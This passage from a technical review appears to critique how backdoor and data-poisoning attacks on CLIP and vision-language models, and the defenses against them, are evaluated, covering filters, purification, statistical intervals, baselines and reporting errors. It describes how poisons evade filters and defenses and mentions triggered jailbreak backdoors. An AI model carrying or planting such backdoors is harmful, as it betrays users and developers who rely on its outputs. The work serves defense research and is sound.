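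The large gap between CBV and the earlier clean-label attacks may be partly due to the setup. The earlier attacks come from image and video classification, where a model has to learn only a class, and Guo and colleagues used one common setting for all of them instead of tuning each. The table also omits how often clean models mention a dog for the same triggered photos. An attack counts as successful if the word "dog" appears anywhere in the answer, so a photo of a person walking a dog could count. If clean models mentioned a dog 8% of the time, the earlier attacks would have had almost no effect, and CBV's true gain would be about 77 points.

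The attack's ASR falls to about 60% when the poisoning rate is reduced to 2%. The attack also lowers captioning scores on clean images. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 131.2 to 121.1, which a developer with a clean reference model might notice. InstructBLIP's score fell by only about one point.

Four defenses failed against CBV. Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons left the backdoor intact. TIJO, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, found about 30% of the backdoors. STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which also looks for signs of a trigger, could not tell the attacked cases from clean ones. All four look for the backdoor after training, and none checks captions or filters the training data. It is odd that Guo and colleagues did not test a defense that does, since CBV's main advantage is that its pairs look clean. They did not adapt CBV to any of the four defenses, so its success against them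 comes from the basic design.

### Independent tests of data filters

The missing test came a few months later. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran filters on 19 attacks, including Shadowcast, CBV and MP-Nav, a related attack on vision-language models. CLIPScore is the ordinary consistency score, VDC uses pretrained vision-language models to check whether picture and text agree, and Detect-CLIP appears to be the sparse-neighborhood detector of Huang and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of poisons removed, with the share of clean data removed in brackets:

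| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch backdoor, for comparison | 97.4% (4.6%) | 98.4% (31.0%) | 4.8% (5.0%) | 100% (4.5%) |
| Shadowcast | 0% (5.2%) | 14.0% (23.4%) | 50.0% (5.0%) | 100% (7.4%) |
| MP-Nav | 0% (5.1%) | 0% (23.4%) | 10.0% (2.7%) | 100% (4.5%) |
| CBV | 7.6% (4.9%) | 8.0% (10.6%) | 12.8% (4.9%) | 90.0% (5.8%) |

Dropping 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of the poisons. CLIPScore caught none of Shadowcast's, so with this encoder the poisons scored higher for caption match than many unpoisoned pairs. This is probably because ordinary web captions are often poor, while Shadowcast's are accurate. VDC did worse than chance on both Shadowcast and MP-Nav.

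TraceGuard uses CLIP ViT-B/32, a small public CLIP model, and CLIPScore probably does too. If so, the 0% comes from a different encoder than the attacker's. The score from LLaVA-1.5's own encoder should be much lower, but nobody has reported it.

#### How TraceGuard finds them

TraceGuard compares each example with its neighbors in the dataset. Its most useful signal against Shadowcast follows two routes from example $i$. One goes to images similar to its image and from there to examples with similar captions. The other starts with similar captions and goes on to similar images. With $P_x$ and $P_y$ for tables of weights that link each example to its nearest image and text neighbors, the signal is

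$$D(i)=\big\|(P_xP_y)_{i,:}-(P_yP_x)_{i,:}\big\|_2$$

For an unaltered banana photo, both routes lead to bananas. If the encoder places the altered photo near dogs, one route leads to dogs and the other to bananas, so $D(i)$ is large. $D(i)$ alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons and 75% of MP-Nav's. The full method combines six such measurements and removes the examples that rank as suspicious on several of them.

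The good result may have another explanation. Shadowcast adds many pictures of one subject, with captions that all stress the same name, to a small and varied dataset. A filter could single them out as a tight group on an unusual topic even if nobody had altered a pixel. Li and colleagues found that TraceGuard removes 5% to 10% of datasets that contain no poison, and 20% of one that mixes several sources, so it does discard harmless groups. A tester could settle this by planting the same photos and captions with unaltered pixels, as a control, and counting how many the filter removes. If it removes them all, it is detecting the topic.

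On MP-Nav, filtering lowered the ASR from 94.33% to 0.67%, but it lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 88.33% to 74.17%. Removing the same amount of data with perfect knowledge of the poisons lowered accuracy slightly more, by 17 points, so the filter's mistakes can't explain the loss. One explanation is that clean-label poisons are truthful examples of the concept they show, so a model trained without them learns that concept less well.

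The CBV row has a bigger problem, because the attack did not work in this replication even without a defense. It reached only 4.4% on its own success measure, far below the 84% to 88% that Guo and colleagues report, and 6.8% after filtering. The 90% detection rate is still informative about the images, but the test cannot show that filtering stops the attack. Either the replication differs from the original in some important detail or CBV depends heavily on its setup.

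Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works, but did not adapt Shadowcast or CBV. For MP-Nav, they reworded the captions in up to eight ways, and the filter still caught every poison. An attacker who also changed the images could evade the filter on BadCLIP++, but this cut the attack's undefended ASR from 87.40% to 8.07%. It is unknown whether evading the filter would weaken a clean-label attack as much. The filter also missed the BadCLIP++ poisons at every tested poisoning rate below 5%, so a tester should try clean-label attacks at lower rates too.

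### Cleaning the pixels

Since the harm is in the pixels, a developer can also keep all the pairs and try to remove it by processing every image. Compression and cropping are the simplest ways to do this, but the Shadowcast results suggest that they are not enough once the attacker prepares for them. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports something similar for preference training, in which a vision-language model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its clean preference poisoning attack withstood image augmentation and JPEG compression. Three filters that look for outliers among the image features also did poorly at separating the poisons from clean data. One of them, DAO, comes from the same work on sparse neighborhoods as Detect-CLIP.

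Purification is a stronger option. A diffusion model adds noise to each image and then reconstructs it, which tends to remove small changes and keep the visible content. Li and colleagues mention DataElixir, a defense that purifies suspicious images this way and then relabels them. Relabeling would not help here, since the labels are already right, but the reconstruction might. Shadowcast and Nightshade look vulnerable because they depend on small, precise changes. CBV could be harder to remove because a diffusion model generated its images, so they already resemble that kind of model's output. A visible patch would probably survive light purification too.

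None of the papers on these four attacks reports a purification test. A fair test would include an attacker who runs the poison through purification while crafting it, as Xu and colleagues did with compression. It would also include a control model trained on purified clean data, because rebuilding every image removes detail that the model could have learned from.

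## Measuring and reporting the result

A tester who runs a sound attack with the right controls can still publish a misleading number, for instance by using too small a sample or putting a figure in the wrong column of a table.

### What 24 images can show

The attack in *ToxicTextCLIP* pairs one chosen image with 35 fluent captions about something else. The researchers picked 24 images at random, gave each a random target class, and counted how many the trained model assigned to their target class. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports a success rate of 95.83% (23 of 24) without a defense and 70.83% (17 of 24) under RoCLIP, which trains each image on the most similar caption from a pool instead of its own.

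The attacker could have chosen any image, so the interesting quantity is the success rate over all of them. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96\ \text{for 95\%}$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down near 0% and 100%. For 23 of 24 it gives an upper limit of 104%. These are the Wilson intervals for the models trained on CC3M, where mmPoison is an earlier attack that reuses ordinary captions of the target class:

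| Attack | Defense | Reported ASR | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | None | 95.83% | 23 of 24 | 80% to 99% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | CleanCLIP | 75.00% | 18 of 24 | 55% to 88% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | RoCLIP | 70.83% | 17 of 24 | 51% to 85% |
| mmPoison | None | 62.50% | 15 of 24 | 43% to 79% |
| mmPoison | RoCLIP | 33.33% | 8 of 24 | 18% to 53% |

The new captions probably work better than the old ones. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap as large as 23 against 15 would turn up about 1% of the time. But RoCLIP and CleanCLIP differ by only one image, which is too little to rank them. The researchers also ran the attack with each of its two components removed in turn. It fooled the model on 21 images in one case and on 20 in the other, so that test can't show which component matters more. The researchers match these two results to the components one way in their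 table and the opposite way in their text.

Reporting each image's result both with and without the defense would give more information from the same 24 images. RoCLIP lowered the count by six, but the published totals fit both six images saved with none lost and seven saved with one lost. A split at least as lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second.

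In the same comparison, the researchers report an ASR of 64.17% on CC3M under SafeCLIP, which trains the match between images and captions mainly on pairs it classifies as safe. That figure cannot come from a single set of 24 images, because 15 of 24 is 62.50% and 16 of 24 is 66.67%. An average over five runs would fit, since 77 of 120 is 64.17%, but the paper mentions no repeated runs for its attack results. Every other single-image ASR under these defenses is also a whole number of 24ths, which would be very unlikely if they were all averages. A misprint for 54.17%, or 13 of 24, seems at least as plausible.

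A confidence interval is needed even when a defense stops every attack. If it stops all 24 attacks, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still 14%. To get that limit below 1%, a tester needs 381 targets with no successful attacks.

Backdoor tests rarely use too few images. An ASR of 89.60% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images has a confidence interval of only about 0.3 points either way, but it comes from one trained model, and a second training run could change the result by much more. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) gives an example. Fine-pruning, a defense that removes neurons that clean inputs hardly activate, worked on one network with a patch backdoor. It failed on the same backdoor after the researchers trained the network with different settings, because the backdoor's neurons then responded to clean inputs as well.

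The tester should repeat the training and report every run. If three runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±12 points. With five runs and the same standard deviation, it is about ±6. The tester should also repeat the experiment with different target classes. BadCLIP++ targets "banana" in its main experiments, as CleanCLIP's tests and BadCLIP did, and all the text backdoors in ToxicTextCLIP target boats.

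### The rate without an attack

A clean model sometimes gives the answer the attacker wants. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of twelve attacks on two vision-language models, includes jailbreak attacks, in which the trigger should make the model comply with harmful requests. A clean LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of these requests. With a patch backdoor, the model complied with 32.3% when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent. The patch added about six points, and compliance was still below the clean model's, so reporting only the 32.3% would overstate the attack's success.

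In the BadCLIP++ paper, Liang and colleagues omit a no-attack baseline from a test that needs one. They train classifiers on the image vectors for several datasets, and where a dataset lacks the target class, they count a related, broader class instead. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of cat and dog photos, BadCLIP++ scores 72.91% by this count. The slight-warping attack scores 71.24%, although it gets 0.00% on ImageNet. If the broader class is "dog", the mix of breeds could explain both scores, because 25 of the 37 breeds are dogs and a clean model would score about 68% without any trigger.

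Attacks that fail even without a defense can also distort a comparison. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, the attacks mmPoison and VLTrojan have ASRs of only 2.86% and 2.69% with no defense. Their ASRs are also near zero under most defenses, so averaging over all attacks would make it look as if each defense had stopped them.

### Counting what a filter leaves behind

Papers on filters usually report the share of poisons caught. A filter that catches 95% of 1,500 poisoned pairs leaves 75, which was enough to plant a backdoor in the smaller training sets of the 2021 experiments. The tester can't tell from the detection rate whether the remaining poisons are enough for a particular victim, so they have to train a model on the data the filter kept and measure its ASR.

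Catching poisons also costs clean data. If $\pi$ is the share of poison in the dataset, $T$ the share of poisons the filter flags and $F$ the share of clean pairs it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged pairs that are really poison is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a dataset has a billion pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the filter catches 95%:

| Share of clean pairs flagged | Clean pairs lost | Clean pairs lost per poison caught |
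|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 35,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 7,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 700 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.7 |

If a filter flags 5% of a billion pairs, nobody can check all 50 million by hand, so the developer has to drop them all or none. Dropping them may do little harm, especially if they are badly captioned. It does more harm if the filter mostly flags rare subjects, because the model then loses the few examples it had of them. Overall accuracy won't reflect much of that damage.

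The filters that Liang and colleagues ran on their poisoned data show how far a detection rate can be from a useful result. Besides VDC and DAO, they used PSBD, which looks for unusual uncertainty in a model's predictions. Applied to their 500,000 pairs with 1,500 BadCLIP++ poisons, the published rates imply:

| Filter | Poisons caught | Poisons left | Clean pairs lost | Poisoning rate, originally 0.30% |
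|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | 68.38% | about 474 | Not reported | Unknown |
| VDC | 58.21% | about 627 | about 147,000 | 0.18% |
| PSBD | 0.30% | about 1,495 | about 251,000 | 0.60% |

PSBD threw out half of the clean data and almost none of the poison, so it doubled the poisoning rate. Dropping half of the pairs at random would have removed 750 poisons. DAO's 68% can't be judged without knowing how many clean pairs it removed. The main results for these three filters cover only detection, not ASR after retraining. In the earlier BadCLIP paper, Liang and colleagues did report ASR after filtering and fine-tuning, and it was 89.03% for BadCLIP.

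Evaluations of whole-model scanners should also account for how rare backdoored models are. In the BadCLIP++ experiments, the scanner SEER flagged 20% of BadCLIP++ models and 10% of clean ones. At those rates, if one downloaded model in a thousand has this kind of backdoor, nearly every alarm is false. All the detection rates in that comparison are multiples of 10%, which suggests ten trials each. If so, DECREE detected one of ten BadCLIP++ models and three of ten BadCLIP models, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 40% and 11% to 60%.

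### What a defense costs a clean model

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses published from 2018 to 2025. They write that researchers too rarely report how a defense behaves when there is no attack. This matters because someone who downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and has to accept the drawbacks of cleaning it either way.

The BadCLIP++ experiments include this control for every defense that has an ASR. The clean model starts at 59.69%:

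| Defense | Clean accuracy of a model without a backdoor | ASR of BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.38% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 55.44% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 56.01% | 96.32% |
| TSC | 56.39% | 99.99% |
| ABL (unlearns suspicious pairs) | 47.21% | 99.91% |
| UBT (unlearns suspicious pairs) | 59.12% | 98.67% |
| RoCLIP | 58.32% | 97.05% |
| SafeCLIP | 20.94% | 0.37% |

CleanCLIP lowers an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 4.25 points, or about 2,100 more mistakes on ImageNet's validation images. Plain fine-tuning lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so the loss seems to come from further training on 100,000 CC3M pairs rather than from CleanCLIP's self-supervised term. Researchers who compare only poisoned models before and after cleaning might attribute part of that loss to the attack.

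SafeCLIP is the only defense here that stops BadCLIP++, but Liang and colleagues judge the resulting model, with 21% accuracy, almost unusable. That judgment may be too harsh. SafeCLIP is a pre-training method, and its accuracy is close to the 19% that Bansal and colleagues got by training CLIP from scratch on 3 million pairs with no defense. If SafeCLIP also started from scratch, most of the accuracy loss comes from having so little data. The fair baseline would be an undefended model trained from scratch on the same pairs.

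### Choosing settings without seeing the ASR

The results of cleaning methods depend on their learning rates, loss weights and thresholds. In experiments on a standard image classifier, *BackdoorBench* (2024) found most attacks and defenses sensitive to a few critical settings. A tester who has the trigger can pick the setting with the lowest ASR, but a real defender cannot measure ASR.

Choosing the setting with the lowest measured ASR also makes a defense look better than it is, because some measurements are low by chance. Suppose a defense is useless at ten different settings, the true ASR is 70% at all of them, and the tester measures each on 24 targets. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 55% on average, so the defense will seem to prevent about a fifth of successful attacks when the difference is only noise. A tester who chooses settings by ASR needs a fresh set of targets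 for the reported figure.

A defender can instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, tune the defense against it, and use the same settings against the unknown one. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which studies a backdoor that can steer an image classifier toward any class, did something close to this. It took its defense settings from earlier work that had optimized them against a simple patch. For two of the defenses, a new search on the new attack found no significant improvement, so settings tuned on a known trigger can carry over to another. They may not always do so. In *Perturb and Recover*, striped patches survived a CleanCLIP defense that did well against noise, so the planted trigger should have some structure.

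The same study capped the loss of clean accuracy at 2% and weakened one defense to stay within the cap. For fine-tuning, it found that the ASR falls linearly as the defender gives up more accuracy. The ASRs of two defenses are therefore comparable only at the same loss of accuracy. A two-point cap would have ruled out the CleanCLIP run in the table above, which lost more than four points.

Extensive tuning of a defense strengthens a finding that it fails, like that of Verma and colleagues on CleanCLIP. But such tuning can weaken a finding that the defense works, so the tester should choose the settings by a rule written down before seeing any attack success rates.

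### Figures that change on the way to the abstract

In the BadCLIP++ abstract, Liang and colleagues claim an attack success rate (ASR) above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, with a drop in clean accuracy below 0.8%. But eleven of the nineteen defenses they tested are scanners, filters and test-time checks, for which they mainly report detection measures. Under the other eight, the ASR is above 99.90% for four, between 96% and 99% for three, and 0.37% for SafeCLIP.

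In the results, "above 99.90%" describes the undefended attack on four altered versions of ImageNet, including one of sketches, and the 0.77-point drop is also for the undefended model. The abstract seems to attribute both numbers to the defenses.

Another sentence there puts the attack 11.4 points ahead of the baselines. In zero-shot classification without a defense, BadCLIP++ leads BadCLIP by 1.2 points. The 11.4-point lead matches the linear probe results on ImageNet, where BadCLIP++ reached 87.43% and BadCLIP 76.00%. But the BadCLIP paper reported 99.14% for BadCLIP on a linear probe with the same dataset. The two set-ups may differ, but measured against the older figure, BadCLIP++ would be about 12 points worse than BadCLIP.

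Copying between papers caused a different error. Several baseline results in the BadCLIP++ table of fine-tuning defenses are identical to those in the BadCLIP paper, and for the sine-wave attack (SIG) they sit one column too far to the right:

| ASR of the sine-wave attack | No defense | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP paper | 80.38% | 30.89% | 21.72% |
| BadCLIP++ paper | 89.48% | 80.38% | 30.89% |

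Plain fine-tuning lowers this attack's success rate by 49 points in the older figures and by 9 in the newer ones. Liang and colleagues cite the drop to 80.38% as a sign that fine-tuning works against pixel-based attacks. The slip is hard to notice because a drop from 89.48%, the new undefended figure, to 80.38% looks like the result of an ordinary weak defense.

Their ablation text has a similar fault. They write that the version with both new trigger losses keeps an ASR of 81.83% after fine-tuning and 89.61% after CleanCLIP. Their table lists that version at 89.61% after fine-tuning and 66.23% after CleanCLIP, and the 81.83% is for a different version. The text therefore overstates the ASR after CleanCLIP by 23 points.

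These slips don't change the main finding that the full attack survives CleanCLIP at 99.98%. They are also common enough that they aren't necessarily a sign of bad faith. Even Abad and colleagues, in a careful review of evaluation, count 16 defenses in the abstract and 15 in the list of contributions. But readers of abstracts quote the wrong figures, and later authors copy the shifted rows. A tester can avoid most of these errors by generating tables from the result files and checking each number in the abstract against a specific table cell.

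### From one million pairs to 400 million

The victim models in ToxicTextCLIP train on one million image-text pairs, whereas OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million. Training on a small sample is reasonable for a university group, and the results are good evidence that the captions work in principle. They don't establish how many captions an attacker would need for a web-scale model.

The researchers varied the dataset's size but kept the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisons grew with the data. Success leveled off, and they concluded that the attack stays effective "in large-scale settings". If success depends on the rate, 35 captions per million pairs becomes 14,000 captions for one image at 400 million pairs. If it depends on the number of poisons, as the 2021 backdoor experiments suggest, 35 might still be enough, or nearly. Keeping the number at 35 while the dataset grows would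 test this. A sound test includes both series, for example at 1, 3 and 10 million pairs, and identifies the series used for extrapolation.

The 2023 simulation on LAION-400M ran at web scale, but its attacker could not write captions, so its success rate does not apply to ToxicTextCLIP.

Clean accuracy is also hard to compare across training-set sizes. ToxicTextCLIP's undefended model reaches 33.43% after training on one million CC3M pairs, more than the 19% that Bansal and colleagues got from three million. But Bansal and colleagues classified ImageNet photos, while the ToxicTextCLIP figure comes from the CC3M validation set, which has captions but no class labels. The ToxicTextCLIP paper does not explain how this set was used as a classification test.

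Other work on CLIP pre-training has the same limit, and Verma and colleagues use at most 6 million pairs. Defenses for ordinary classifiers are usually tested on even smaller datasets. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defenses in their review used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images, and only about 20% used ImageNet. When they re-tested selected defenses on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defenses performed well below their published claims.

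Standard benchmarks don't yet test defenses for contrastive pre-training. BackdoorBench covers ordinary classifiers, and BackdoorVLM compares attacks on models that generate text. Anyone evaluating such a defense therefore has to assemble the attacks, controls and cleaning data themselves.

### A checklist

| An honest evaluation includes | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| What the attacker controls, and the number of poisons as well as the rate | BadCLIP++ keeps 99.98% after CleanCLIP when the attacker runs the training, and 81% when they only plant data |
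| The ASR of the same poison on a freshly trained, undefended model | OTCCLIP's 0% under its adaptive attack has no such control |
| An attack that optimizes against the defense's own score | CGD's self-test reused attacks that ignore the scores it computes |
| The same count on a clean model with triggered inputs | A set of pet photos that are mostly dogs can produce an "ASR" of about 70% |
| Counts and intervals | One image separates RoCLIP from CleanCLIP in ToxicTextCLIP's test |
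| Several training runs and several target classes | Fine-pruning failed on the same backdoor trained with other settings, and most CLIP tests use only "banana" |
| A structured trigger and a clean-label attack | CleanCLIP left a noise patch at 14% and a striped one at 62%, and a consistency filter caught 3 of 1,500 clean-label poisons |
| For a filter, the poisons left, the clean pairs lost and the ASR after retraining | PSBD doubled the poisoning rate |
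| The accuracy of a clean model after the defense | CleanCLIP cost 4.25 points with no backdoor to remove |
| Settings chosen by a rule that does not use the ASR | Ten equally useless settings can make a 70% ASR look like 55% |
| A search for altered triggers, with a poison-free model as control | CleanCLIP's average ASR rose from 27% to 80% when the attacker adjusted the trigger |
| A test of each way people will use the model | One backdoor scored 10% in zero-shot classification and 100% in a classifier on image vectors |
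| Two or more dataset sizes with the number of poisons held fixed | ToxicTextCLIP's scale test raised the number along with the data |
| Public code and result files | CleanerCLIP left a visible patch at 0.45% in one paper and 38.77% in another |
| Every figure in the abstract traced to one cell of a table | "Above 99.90%" under nineteen defenses |
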